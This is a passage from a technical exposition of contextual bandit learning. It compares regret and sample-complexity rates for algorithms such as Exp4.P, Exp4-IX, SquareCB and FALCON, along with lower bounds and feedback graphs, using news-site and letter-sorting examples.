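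Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every instance of common problem types without contexts, such as those with linear rewards. Problems with contexts and linear rewards have no decoys if each action's features vary in every direction and independently of the other actions' features. This agrees with the earlier results on diversity. If the learner knows only that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards, decoys are common again, because each observation is informative only about similar cases.

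Where greedy learning succeeds, the success is mostly due to the problem rather than the algorithm. When there are no decoys, the average regret of every algorithm that stops using policies it has identified as inferior also shrinks to zero. Greedy methods also do well on many benchmark datasets, but anyone who relies on them needs some reason to believe that their own problem has no decoys.

### Why supervised learners can be greedy

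Agarwal and Kakade write that with full information "there is no need to explore". A learner that always follows the policy with the highest total reward so far has low regret, without assuming that contexts are diverse or that rewards take a particular form.

The website's bad start would do no lasting harm under full information. The learner would still show A for a while, but it would also find out whether each visitor would have clicked on B, so its data wouldn't depend on which story it showed. After 300 visitors it would have 300 observations of each story. With exploration, this took 600 visitors, a ratio of K = 2.

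## Learning while every choice counts

Showing two stories to 300 visitors each reveals which story is better, but half of the 600 visitors see the worse one. A website that earns money from every click has to weigh this loss against what it learns. Regret is the total loss over all T rounds, so a learner with low regret has to collect its data mostly through good choices.

### Three regret rates

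The explore-first learner chooses at random for n rounds and then follows the policy with the highest estimated value. Each random round costs at most 1 in reward. The policy it settles on falls short of the best by about √(K·ln N/n), so the total regret is at most about

n + T·√(K·ln N/n).

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at n = (T/2)^(2/3)·(K·ln N)^(1/3), which gives a regret of order T^(2/3)·(K·ln N)^(1/3). Beygelzimer and colleagues compare this rate with the rates for supervised learning and the best bandit methods. Setting each regret divided by T equal to ε and solving for T gives the number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε.

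| Learner | Regret over T rounds | Rounds for average regret ε | City office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | √(T·ln N) | ln N/ε² | 5,500 |
| Bandit, best methods | √(KT·ln N) | K·ln N/ε² | 55,000 |
| Bandit, explore first | T^(2/3)·(K·ln N)^(1/3) | K·ln N/ε³ | 1,105,000 |

The last column uses K = 10, N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05. It leaves out constants, so only the ratios between its entries are informative. Because average regret falls like 1/√T, an algorithm with √K times the regret needs K times as many rounds to reach the same average.

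Exploring first requires much more data. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes about K·ln N/ε² random rounds, as before. But to keep the average regret near ε, those rounds can make up only a fraction ε of the total, so the total must be about K·ln N/ε³. That is K/ε times as many rounds as full information requires, or 200 times as many for the office, and the ratio grows as ε shrinks.

The best length of the exploration phase depends on T, which a website seldom knows in advance. Langford and Zhang's Epoch-Greedy algorithm doesn't need to know T. It repeatedly makes one random choice, then follows the best policy so far for about 1/ε_n rounds, where ε_n bounds that policy's shortfall after n random choices. When the bound is 0.05, for example, the learner makes about 20 greedy choices for every random one. Each cycle adds at most 3 to the regret, and total regret is at most three times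 the best bound available to an explore-first learner that knows T.

Epoch-Greedy can do much better if one policy clearly beats all the others. If the best policy's value exceeds every other policy's by at least Δ, a version that estimates this gap from the data has regret of order K·(ln N + ln T)/Δ² for small gaps. Large policy classes rarely have a large gap, because they usually contain many nearly identical policies. With Δ = 0.001, K·ln N/Δ² is about 138 million for the office.

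### Two ways of exploring that fail

Epoch-Greedy and explore-first learn only from their random rounds. To reach a regret of √(KT·ln N), an algorithm has to use the data from its other rounds too. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that two natural ways of doing this can fail badly, even when rewards come from a fixed distribution. Both methods keep a list of the policies that could still be the best, given the data so far, and randomize among them.

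One version picks uniformly among all actions that at least one policy on the list recommends. Suppose action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 always earns 0. In each round, one of 1,000 policies, chosen at random, recommends action 0, and the other 999 recommend action 1. Each policy makes about ten mistakes over 10,000 rounds, so all of them are good. But the learner takes action 0 half the time and misses out on a total reward of about 5,000.

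The other version picks a policy at random from the list each round and follows it. This fails when the list has one good policy among many bad ones. Suppose a million policies always choose an action that earns nothing, and one policy always chooses an action that earns 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner has a 99% chance of never picking the good policy. It then sees only zeros, so it has no reason to remove any policy from the list, and it earns 10,000 less than the good policy would have.

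In the example with 1,000 good policies, the learner ignores how many policies support each action. In the example with one good policy, it leaves an action untried because only one policy supports it. A successful method must give more probability to actions with more support while still trying those with little.

### Exp4.P step by step

Exp4, an algorithm due to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, does this by giving each policy a weight. Exp4.P, the version of Beygelzimer and colleagues, adds a term that makes the result reliable in individual runs. All N weights start at 1, and the learner sets a minimum probability p_min = √(ln N/(KT)). Each round then has five steps:

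1. For each action a, the learner adds up the weights of the policies that choose a in context x and divides by the total weight. Calling this share s(a), it sets p(a|x) = (1 − K·p_min)·s(a) + p_min.
2. It draws an action from these probabilities and observes the reward r.
3. For each policy i, it computes the importance-weighted reward ŷᵢ, which is r/p(a|x) if the policy agrees with the action taken and 0 otherwise.
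4. For each policy it also computes v̂ᵢ = 1/p(πᵢ(x)|x), the inverse probability of the action that the policy would have taken.
5. It multiplies the policy's weight by exp[(p_min/2)·(ŷᵢ + v̂ᵢ·√(ln(N/δ)/(KT)))].

This procedure handles both examples above. When 999 out of 1,000 equally weighted policies recommend action 1, that action gets nearly all the probability. When one good policy is hidden among a million bad ones, p_min is about 0.026 for K = 2 and T = 10,000, so the learner tries the good action about once in 38 rounds at the start. Each success multiplies the good policy's weight by more than 1.6, and within several hundred rounds that policy outweighs all the others combined.

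The term with v̂ᵢ is the main addition to Exp4. In the derivation for a random log, the second moment of a weighted estimate was at most the inverse probability of the policy's action. So v̂ᵢ measures how unreliable the estimate is, and the learner gives a bonus to policies whose estimates are unreliable.

Without the bonus, bad luck can make a good policy look bad. Suppose a perfect sorting rule relies on departments that the learner chooses with probability 0.001. Over 10,000 letters, the learner gets ten matches on average, each worth 1,000 in the estimate, for a correct total of 10,000. But there is a 7% chance of five or fewer matches, which would make the rule look at most half as good as it is. The rule's weight then stays too low, so the learner keeps choosing those departments rarely and gets little data to correct the mistake.

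Such errors average out over many repetitions, so Exp4's expected regret is of order √(KT·ln N). Beygelzimer and colleagues note, however, that in a single run its regret per round can be of order T^(−1/4). At that rate, halving the regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four. They prove that when the bonus is added, with probability at least 1−δ, no policy's true total reward exceeds its estimate plus a margin built from the bonuses. The learner is then unlikely to undervalue the best policy by much.

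For the office, the bonus matters mostly for departments that the learner rarely tries. With the 2.65 million rounds calculated below, √(ln(N/δ)/(KT)) is about 0.00083. If a rule picks a department that the learner tries with probability 0.001, the rule gets a bonus equivalent to an extra reward of 0.83 for that letter, whether or not the letter goes there. If the learner tries the department with probability 0.5, the bonus is less than 0.002.

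### How many rounds the guarantee requires

With probability at least 1−δ, the regret of Exp4.P is at most

6·√(KT·ln(N/δ)).

To bring the average regret down to ε, the learner therefore needs

T = 36·K·ln(N/δ)/ε².

For K = 10, N = 1,000,000, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, ln(N/δ) is 18.42 and T is about 2.65 million. At this T, p_min is about 0.0007, so the learner sends about 0.7% of letters to a department chosen uniformly at random.

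The theorem requires ln(N/δ) ≤ KT and a policy class that includes a policy choosing uniformly at random, which the learner can add. The learner must also know T in advance. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds for any sequence of contexts and rewards, as long as the rewards in a round do not depend on the learner's random choice in that round. Explore-first needs letters to come from a fixed distribution. Even then, combining its regret formula with the Bernstein bound for a random log gives a requirement of about 83 million letters for an average regret of 0.05, including 1.4 million for exploration.

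Much of the 2.65 million comes from the constant 6, which enters as its square. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, lowers the constant with a small change to the estimate. The learner works with losses (1 minus the reward) and divides the observed loss by p(a|x) + γ instead of p(a|x), for a small γ > 0. This makes every loss look slightly smaller than it is on average, especially for rarely chosen actions. The optimism has the same purpose as the bonus in Exp4.P, and the extra γ also prevents any single estimate from exceeding 1/γ. Neu's algorithm, Exp4-IX, needs no minimum probability. Its regret is at most

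2·√(2KT·ln N) + (√(2KT/ln N) + 1)·ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1−δ. For the office this means about 628,000 letters, close to the 617,000 that the Bernstein bound required for a log of purely random choices. The learner with the random log sends 90% of its letters to the wrong department while it learns. Exp4-IX has an average regret of at most 0.05 over the same period.

*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) gives a slightly better rate, √(KT·ln(N/K)), as the best upper bound when there are at least as many policies as actions. For the office, this replaces ln N = 13.8 with ln(N/K) = 11.5. With fewer policies than actions, the optimal rate is √(NT), which agrees with the earlier finding that separate trials are then better than uniform choice. These rates hold for any bounded rewards, but regret can be lower in problems with one correct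 label per context.

### Low regret and a good final policy

Li, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that low-regret methods can find a policy within ε of the best, with confidence 1−δ, after about K·ln(N/δ)/ε² rounds. So in the worst case, keeping regret low does not change the order of the data requirement.

On particular problems, keeping regret low can greatly increase the data needed to identify the best policy. Li and colleagues construct a problem with m equally common contexts, two actions and m policies. Policy i takes action 1 in context i and action 0 everywhere else. The average reward is 1 for the action policy 1 would take and 0 for the other action, with noise added to each observation. To rule out the other policies, a learner has to try the worse action in every context, which means making at least on the order of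 m bad choices. If its regret over T rounds can grow only like √T, it needs on the order of m² rounds to make that many bad choices.

According to Li and colleagues, ignoring constants, a learner with the optimal worst-case regret needs m²/ln m rounds, while their own algorithm, which ignores losses during learning, needs m·ln m. For m = 1,000, these are roughly 145,000 and 6,900 rounds.

Beygelzimer and colleagues observed a similar trade-off on Yahoo's front page. They used a log of 41 million visits in which the site had chosen stories uniformly at random from about 21 candidates. Each algorithm learned on one part of the traffic, and its current best policy then chose stories for the rest. The table shows click rates as multiples of the random policy's rate.

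| Algorithm | Click rate while learning | Click rate of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exp4.P | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| Exp4 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| ε-greedy | 1.38 | 1.43 |

The ε-greedy learner, which usually follows its best policy so far and occasionally chooses at random, earned the most clicks while learning but ended up with the worst policy. Exp4.P explored the most and ended up with the best policy. The quality of the final policy matters more if most visitors are in the part of the traffic where no learning takes place.

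### Infinite classes

Exp4.P can also compete with an infinite class of policies if the class has a finite VC dimension d and the data come from a fixed distribution. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this for two actions. The learner first chooses actions at random for τ rounds, where

τ = √(T·(2d·ln(eT/d) + ln(2/δ))).

The learner uses only the contexts from these rounds. It groups together policies that agree on all τ contexts and keeps one policy from each group. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, there are at most (eτ/d)^d groups. The learner then runs Exp4.P on the policies it has kept.

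Discarding the rest does little harm because policies that agree on many random contexts seldom disagree on others. If two policies differ on n of the T contexts, the probability that they agree on all τ sampled ones is at most e^(−nτ/T). With probability at least 1−δ, the regret against the whole infinite class is at most

9·√(2T·(d·ln(eT/d) + ln(2/δ))).

The VC dimension d replaces ln N, up to a logarithmic factor, just as in supervised learning. The theorem requires a fixed distribution because an adversary who reacts to the learner can make it impossible to compete with even simple classes of finite VC dimension.

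For T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the learner explores for about 16,000 rounds, but the bound on the number of groups is about 10^36, and no computer can store that many weights.

Some policy classes, though not most, have a structure that lets a program compute action probabilities without storing a weight for every policy. In the Yahoo experiment, each policy assigned one of 21 stories to each of five user groups, which gave about four million policies. Each policy's weight was a product of five factors, one per group, so the program could compute all the action probabilities from 5 × 21 = 105 stored numbers.

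### Using a classifier to search the class

A bandit learner can avoid storing a weight for every policy by turning its problem into a series of supervised ones, usually cost-sensitive classification problems. A program that solves these problems takes a list of contexts, with a reward for every action in each, and returns the policy with the highest total reward. Researchers call this program an oracle because the analysis counts only how often the learner uses it.

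Importance weighting turns a log into a dataset of this kind, so Epoch-Greedy needs only one oracle call per random choice. Choosing good exploration probabilities without listing the policies is harder. In 2011, Dudik and colleagues achieved the √(KT·ln N) rate up to logarithmic factors, but the number of oracle calls their method needs grows at least as fast as T⁵, which means on the order of 10^15 calls for 1,000 rounds.

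*Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) reduces this to about √(KT/ln(N/δ)) calls over all T rounds. For the office with 2.65 million letters, that is on the order of 1,200 calls, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner keeps a probability distribution Q over a small number of policies. In each round it draws a policy from Q and follows it, except that every action has at least probability μ of being chosen.

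The learner updates Q at fixed times, for example whenever the number of rounds has doubled. Write Q^μ(a|x) for the resulting probability of action a, and b(π) for the estimated regret of policy π divided by 100μ. The new Q has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Low regret:** the average of b(π) over policies drawn from Q is at most 2K.
- **Enough exploration:** for every policy π in the class, the average of 1/Q^μ(π(x)|x) over past contexts is at most 2K + b(π).

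The exploration condition limits each policy's average inverse probability, which would be K under uniform choice. For policies that look good, the limit is about 2K, so the learner can evaluate them nearly as well as with uniform choice, while Q still puts most of its probability on policies with low estimated regret. The limit is higher for policies that look bad, because a rough estimate is enough to rule them out.

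To find such a Q, the learner starts with no weight on any policy and looks for the policy that most violates the exploration condition. This search is a cost-sensitive classification problem. The learner gives each action in each past context a made-up reward, which is the importance-weighted reward plus a bonus inversely proportional to the action's current probability. It then adds to Q the policy that the oracle returns, and repeats the search until no policy violates the condition. As in Exp4.P, the bonus favours policies that choose rarely tried actions.

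The regret is of order √(KT·ln(TN/δ)) for large T. The result requires contexts and rewards to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, but assumes nothing about how rewards depend on contexts. It also requires an oracle that solves the classification problem exactly. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) point out in *Beyond UCB* that this problem is intractable even for simple classes, so practical versions rely on heuristics.

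Oracle-based methods took longer to reach the √T rate for rewards that don't come from a fixed distribution. Successive papers lowered the regret from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3), which still corresponds to 1/ε³ rounds. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) achieves regret of order √(T·ln N), up to logarithmic factors, for two actions under full information, with one oracle call per round. Extending the method to bandit feedback through uniform exploration brings the rate back to T^(2/3).

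Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, closed this gap up to logarithmic factors. Their learner adds random noise to the policies' scores and follows the policy with the best resulting score. It uses past observations to adjust the size of the noise separately for each context and action. The expected regret is at most a constant times √(KT·ln(2N))·ln(2KT), for any sequence of losses fixed before learning starts. The contexts must still be drawn independently from one distribution, and the learner needs access to extra contexts from it.

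### Choosing actions by predicted reward

Ordinary regression is usually much easier to compute than cost-sensitive classification. Foster and Rakhlin use it in an algorithm called SquareCB. The learner has a class of M reward functions, such as linear models, each of which predicts the reward of every action in every context. A regression algorithm supplies the current prediction f̂(x, a). If â is the action with the highest prediction, every other action gets the probability

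p(a|x) = 1 / (K + γ·(f̂(x, â) − f̂(x, a))),

and â gets what remains. This rule, now known as inverse-gap weighting, goes back to work by Abe and Long in 1999. The number γ controls how strongly the learner favours â. For example, suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.50 for sending a letter to department 7, 0.42 for department 3 and 0.01 for each of the other eight.

| Department | Predicted reward | Probability with γ = 10 | Probability with γ = 1,000 |
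|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 37% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| each of the other eight | 0.01 | 6.7% | 0.2% |

The rule limits the predicted loss from exploration. The probability of an action times its predicted shortfall is always less than 1/γ, so the predicted loss from exploring all the other actions is less than (K−1)/γ per round. With γ = 1,000, this is less than 0.009 per letter. The model may be wrong, and department 3 may be the better choice, but the learner still sends about one such letter in 90 there and uses the verdicts to correct the prediction. A larger γ reduces the loss from exploration but slows these corrections.

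SquareCB sets γ to balance the two effects. Suppose the regression algorithm's total squared error over T rounds exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most R. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the regret is at most

4·√(KT·R) + 8·√(KT·ln(2/δ)).

For a finite class, a suitable regression algorithm has R ≤ 2·ln M, so the number of rounds needed is again of order K·ln(M/δ)/ε². For linear models with d features, R grows like d·ln(T/d). The bandit algorithm uses about as much memory as the regression algorithm and takes about K times as long per round.

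The guarantee assumes that one function in the class gives the true expected reward of every action in every context, which Foster and Rakhlin call "realizability". Under this assumption, rewards can still be noisy, and even the best policy can make many mistakes. The regression algorithm also has to perform well on every possible sequence of contexts and actions, because the learner's earlier choices affect the data it sees later. With such an algorithm, SquareCB works even if an adversary chooses the contexts.

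Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, observe that efficient algorithms with such strong guarantees exist only for some classes. For a general finite class, the known algorithm must go through all M functions in every round. Their own algorithm, FALCON, needs only ordinary least squares on the data collected so far. It refits the model each time the number of rounds doubles, so 2.65 million letters take 22 fits. Between fits it uses the same probability formula, with γ growing roughly as the square root of the number of rounds so far. Its regret is of order √(KT·ln(M·ln T/δ)). Like SquareCB, FALCON needs a class that contains the true reward function, and it also requires contexts and rewards to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) pursues optimal regret through policy optimization instead.

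FALCON predicts greedily, always using the best-fitting model, and randomizes only its choice of action. This randomness is enough to avoid the failure in the two-story news example. Suppose that after the bad start, the model predicts a click rate of 30% for story A and zero for story B. With γ = 100, the learner still shows B with probability 1/(2 + 100 × 0.3), or about 3%. Even if the model stayed the same, about 300 of the next 10,000 visitors would see B, which is plenty to reveal that half of them click on it.

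If no reward function in the class is exactly right, SquareCB's guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. The method of Agarwal and colleagues needs no reward model, so it still competes with the best policy in its class, although that policy may be poor. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that when the class of reward functions contains the true one, the learner competes with the best policy of any kind.

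## Why the factor cannot be removed in general, and what extra information lowers it

The best bandit methods described so far need on the order of K·ln N/ε² rounds to find a policy within ε of the best. If rewards can be arbitrary, no method can do much better. The proof uses a problem in which trying one action gives no information about the others, so each action must be tried separately. Learners can need far less data when a single round gives information about several actions.

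### A problem with many types of visitor

Suppose a news website has K stories and distinguishes m equally common types of visitor. Each type has one favourite story, which its members click on with probability 1/2 + Δ. They click on every other story with probability 1/2. The favourites are random and independent across types, and a visitor's responses to different stories are also independent. The learner competes with every policy that assigns a story to each type. There are K^m such policies, so ln N = m·ln K.

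A policy that picks the wrong story for a type loses Δ on every visitor of that type. With Δ = 4ε, a policy within ε of the best has to pick the favourite for at least three quarters of the types.

For n visitors of a single type, the proof compares a world in which the type has no favourite story (world 0) with K worlds in which its favourite is story 1, story 2, and so on up to story K.

1. The learner shows n stories in total, so in world 0 the average story gets n/K showings.
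2. World 0 and world j differ only in how visitors respond to story j. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart, grows by about 2Δ² with each showing of story j. Showing any other story adds nothing.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two worlds by at most the square root of half their divergence. The chance that the learner returns story j is therefore at most about Δ·√(showings of j) higher in world j than in world 0.
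4. In world 0 the chances of returning the K stories add up to 1, so they average 1/K. Averaged over all the possible favourites, the learner finds the right one with probability at most about 1/K + Δ·√(n/K).

For this to reach three quarters, n must be at least about K·(3/4 − 1/K)²/Δ², which is of order K/ε². With ten stories and ε = 0.05, the bound is roughly 100 visitors of each type. Visitors of one type provide no information about the favourites of another, so the total required is of order m·K/ε².

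The factor of K comes from the second step. With full information, each visitor would add to the divergence for all K stories, so n would replace n/K in the final bound.

The full-information learner still has to tell the favourite apart from ordinary stories that did well by chance. After n visitors, the luckiest ordinary story has an observed click rate about √(ln K/(2n)) above its true rate. This excess stays above Δ until n is about ln K/(2Δ²), so the learner needs on the order of ln K/ε² visitors of each type.

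For this class of policies, bandit feedback therefore requires about K/ln K times as much data, ignoring constants. The ratio is about 4 for ten actions, 22 for a hundred and 145 for a thousand. It is less than K because a bandit learner can drop unpromising actions early and use its remaining rounds on the rest. The median elimination algorithm does this by repeatedly discarding the worse half of the remaining actions.

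Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of order K·(m + ln(1/δ))/ε² for the same class. Their algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors.

### From K/ln K to K

Other policy classes might have a ratio closer to K. Most of the work on this question concerns regret. If the website's T visitors divide equally among m types, each type is an ordinary bandit problem with T/m rounds, which costs any learner regret of order √(K·T/m). Adding this up over m types gives √(mKT), and since m = ln N/ln K, the total is

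√(KT·ln N/ln K).

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Slivkins, gives this lower bound for any K, T and N, and notes that it follows from the lower bound for ordinary bandits. Seldin and Lugosi, who proved the bound in 2016, conjectured that it was the best possible. The best upper bound at the time was √(KT·ln(N/K)). For a thousand actions and a million policies, ln N/ln K is 2 and ln(N/K) is 6.9, so the upper bound implies about 3.5 times as many rounds as the lower bound.

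In *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, Chase, Ito and Mehalel refute the conjecture by proving a lower bound that matches the upper bound. They divide the K actions into about K/2 pairs and assign each pair a separate group of the N policies, which recommend only actions in that pair. In each round, exactly one action in every pair earns a reward. One policy recommends the rewarded action of its pair with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2.

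Choosing either action in a pair reveals both of the pair's rewards, so the learner has full information within a pair. But a large group always contains some policies that do well by chance. With ten actions, a million policies and ε = 0.05, each group has 200,000 policies. After 1,000 rounds on the special policy's pair, that policy has been right about 550 times, but about 170 others in its group have done at least as well. In general, a learner needs on the order of ln(N/K)/ε² rounds to find out whether a group contains the special policy. The learner finds out nothing about the other groups from those rounds, so it has to repeat the test for a large share of the K/2 pairs.

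The total is of order K·ln(N/K)/ε² rounds. A full-information learner observes all the pairs at once and needs only about ln N/ε². The ratio, K·ln(N/K)/ln N, is 8.3 for ten actions and a million policies, and it approaches K as the number of policies grows. So the factor is of order K for some policy classes.

The proof requires an adversary that reacts to the learner. The adversary repeats a group's recommendations until the learner tries that group's pair, so the learner cannot wait for a round with especially informative recommendations. *On the Minimax Regret for Contextual Linear Bandits and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ito, 2024) had already proved the same rate for rounds drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but only for learners that choose a policy before they see the recommendations. Almost all known algorithms, including Exp4, can work this way. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits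 with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proved it for learners with slightly less information than Ito's learners have.

Chase and colleagues conjecture that the bound also holds for unrestricted learners when the adversary can't react. Until someone proves this, Seldin and Lugosi's bound is the strongest for that case. For ten actions and a million policies, the two bounds differ by a factor of about two in the number of rounds.

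### The cost of confidence

These lower bounds hold even at moderate levels of confidence. To see what higher confidence costs, suppose all visitors are of one type, so that a policy is simply a choice of story. By Hoeffding's inequality, a full-information learner needs 2·ln(2K/δ)/ε² visitors. A bandit learner can get the same guarantee by showing each story to that many visitors. For ten stories and ε = 0.05, the requirements are as follows:

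| Confidence | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,081 | 60,807 |
| 99.99% | 9,765 | 97,649 |
| Additional visitors | 3,684 | 36,842 |

The additional confidence requires ten times as much data under bandit feedback as under full information. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, prove that no method can avoid this, except by a constant factor. Finding an action within ε of the best, with failure probability at most δ, takes on the order of K·ln(1/δ)/ε² rounds. Median elimination had already achieved this rate in 2002, but the lower bound known at the time covered only failure probabilities above 1/K, so it did not apply to high confidence.

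In the proof, one story has a click rate of 1/2 + ε/2 and all the others have a rate of 1/2. A reliable learner returns the first story. In an alternative world, some other story j has a rate of 1/2 + ε and is the correct answer. If the learner shows story j only t times, visitors in that world may happen to respond as if its rate were 1/2, and the learner then wrongly returns the first story. The probability of this error shrinks exponentially with t·ε², so keeping it below δ takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² showings of story j. The same reasoning applies to every other story, and each showing counts toward only one of them.

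A learner needs fewer rounds to reach a given confidence if it knows all the click rates but not which story has which rate. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the expected number of rounds is then of order (K + ln(1/δ))/ε². The learner can spend about K/ε² rounds finding a story that is probably the best. Because it knows the best click rate, it can then check this one story for another ln(1/δ)/ε² rounds and start again if the story falls short. Without that knowledge, it would have to rule out every other story to the same level of confidence.

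This saving applies only to the average number of rounds, since an unlucky learner may have to restart several times. If every run must finish within a fixed number of rounds, the learner again needs K·ln(1/δ)/ε² rounds, even when the rates are known.

Running a separate search in each of m contexts takes on the order of m·K·ln(1/δ)/ε² rounds in total. Li and colleagues show that a learner with many contexts needs fewer, because ln(1/δ) can be added to m instead of multiplying it. They explain that comparing two policies takes about K·ln(1/δ)/ε² random rounds, however many contexts there are. The union bound then extends the comparison to all K^m policies. For a thousand types of visitor and 99% confidence, m + ln(1/δ) is about 1,005, while m·ln(1/δ) is about 4,605.

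The same pattern appears in regret. According to *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026), the best regret that a learner can guarantee with probability 1−δ against an adversary that reacts to it, in a problem without contexts, is of order

√(KT·(ln K + ln(1/δ))).

The corresponding rate under full information is √(T·(ln K + ln(1/δ))), so at every confidence level, bandit feedback multiplies the regret by √K and the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret by K.

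### Seeing several rewards, or fewer recommendations

The lower bounds assume that each round reveals only one reward and that this reward carries no information about the others. Single-label classification violates the second assumption, and Erez and colleagues show that K then affects only a term that matters less as ε shrinks. In other problems, the learner can observe more than one reward per round.

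Suppose a website can ask each visitor about M of its K stories, chosen at random. It then learns any particular story's reward with probability M/K. Importance weighting divides by this probability, so the second moment and the range of the estimates fall from K to K/M. With the Bernstein bound for ten actions, a million policies, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives:

| Rewards seen per round | Rounds needed | Multiple of full information |
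|---|---|---|
| 1 | 616,740 | 10 |
| 2 | 308,370 | 5 |
| 5 | 123,348 | 2 |
| 10 | 61,674 | 1 |

Observing a second reward per visitor saves over 300,000 rounds, while going from five rewards to ten saves only about 62,000. The lower bound for the problem with many visitor types changes in the same way. With M rewards per visitor, the learner observes the average story n·M/K times instead of n/K times, so the requirement for each type falls to order K/(M·ε²). It can't fall below the full-information requirement of ln K/ε².

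A learner may also have less information than usual. If the policies are human consultants who charge for each recommendation, it may be too expensive to consult all N of them in every round. In *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013), Kale studies a learner that consults only M of the N policies per round and sees one reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the best regret is of order

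√(min(K, M)·N·T/M).

If the learner consults all N policies, the regret is √(KT), as before. Consulting half of them doubles the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret. If the learner consults K policies or fewer, the regret is √(NT), which is no better than treating each policy as a separate arm.

Agreement among the policies also lowers the factor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret bound depends on how much the policies' recommendations differ in each round. When each policy recommends a single action per round, the bound replaces K with the number of different actions recommended, minus one. Suppose that for a typical letter, a million sorting rules together name only three of the ten departments. The bound then requires about a quarter as many rounds as if they named all ten. The learner doesn't have to know in advance how much the policies will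 agree.

### Feedback graphs

Choosing an action always reveals its own reward, and sometimes reveals the rewards of other actions. A feedback graph connects two actions with a line if choosing either one reveals the other's reward.

Suppose a website has six stories, three about politics and three about sport. A visitor who sees one story also rates the headlines of the other two in its section. The feedback graph consists of two triangles, one for each section.

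The independence number of a graph, written α, is the size of the largest set of actions in which no two are connected. In the example α = 2, because one politics story and one sports story are unconnected, but any three stories include two from the same section. If no stories were connected, α would be 6, and if every pair were connected, it would be 1.

In the regret analysis, K appears as a sum over actions. Each term is the probability of choosing an action divided by the probability of seeing its reward. Under bandit feedback these two probabilities are equal, so every term is 1 and the sum is K. Under full information the learner always sees every reward, so the sum is 1. With a feedback graph, the sum is at most α, whatever probabilities the learner uses. If the website picks uniformly among its six stories, it chooses each story with probability 1/6 and sees that story's reward with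 probability 1/2, so the sum is 6 × (1/6)/(1/2) = 2.

The best achievable regret over long periods is of order √(αT) instead of √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. For α separate groups of ν actions each, Ito cites a more precise rate of √(αT·ln ν) from Chen and colleagues. For the two sections, this rate is √(2T·ln 3).

The independence number describes regret, but it can overstate how many examples a learner needs to find a good final policy. Suppose one of the six stories is a news summary, and visitors who see it also rate the other five stories. Those five have no connections among themselves, so α = 5. But a learner that does not need to limit its losses during training can show the summary to every visitor and observe all six rewards.

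| Connections among six stories | α | Order of regret | Examples needed, as a multiple of full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | √(6T) | 6 |
| two sections of three | 2 | √(2T) | 2 |
| summary connected to the other five | 5 | √(5T) | 1 |
| all connected | 1 | √T | 1 |

The multiples in the last column compare the importance-weighted bounds, and the regret column omits constants and logarithms. If the summary is unpopular, showing it reduces clicks, so a learner with low regret can show it only rarely and has to learn about the other five stories mostly by showing them one at a time.

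### Rewards that share features

In a linear model, the reward of action a in context x is φ(x, a)·θ plus noise, where φ(x, a) is a list of d known features and θ is an unknown list of d weights. For a news story, the features might include its length, its topic and how often the visitor has clicked on that topic. A click on one football story then helps the learner predict clicks on all the others, because it helps the learner estimate weights that they share.

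Li and colleagues compare how many rounds a linear policy class requires with and without the assumption that rewards are linear. If rewards can be arbitrary, about K·d/ε² rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. If rewards are linear, about d²/ε² are enough. With 1,000 stories and 20 features, linearity lowers the bound from 20,000/ε² to 400/ε², a fiftyfold reduction. With ten stories, the bound for arbitrary rewards is already 200/ε², so assuming linearity doesn't improve it. Full information requires about d/ε² rounds for linear policies with arbitrary rewards, so by these bounds linearity replaces the factor of K with a factor of d.

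Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) state the current rate more precisely in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*. After T rounds, the returned policy falls short of the best by about √(β·d/T), so β·d/ε² rounds are enough to get within ε of the best. In general β is of order d, up to logarithms, which gives d²/ε². If there are few contexts and actions, β can be as small as the logarithm of their number, which brings the requirement close to d/ε².

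These rates apply to learners that cannot choose their contexts. Brunskill and colleagues study learners that can also choose their training contexts, as when a clinical trial recruits patients with a rare condition. In one of their examples with d = 10, one type of patient makes up 91% of the population and nine rare types make up 1% each. For each rare type, the learner can discover one treatment's effect only by treating patients of that type. Observing each rare type 100 times takes about 10,000 patients if they arrive at random, but only 900 if the learner recruits them by type.

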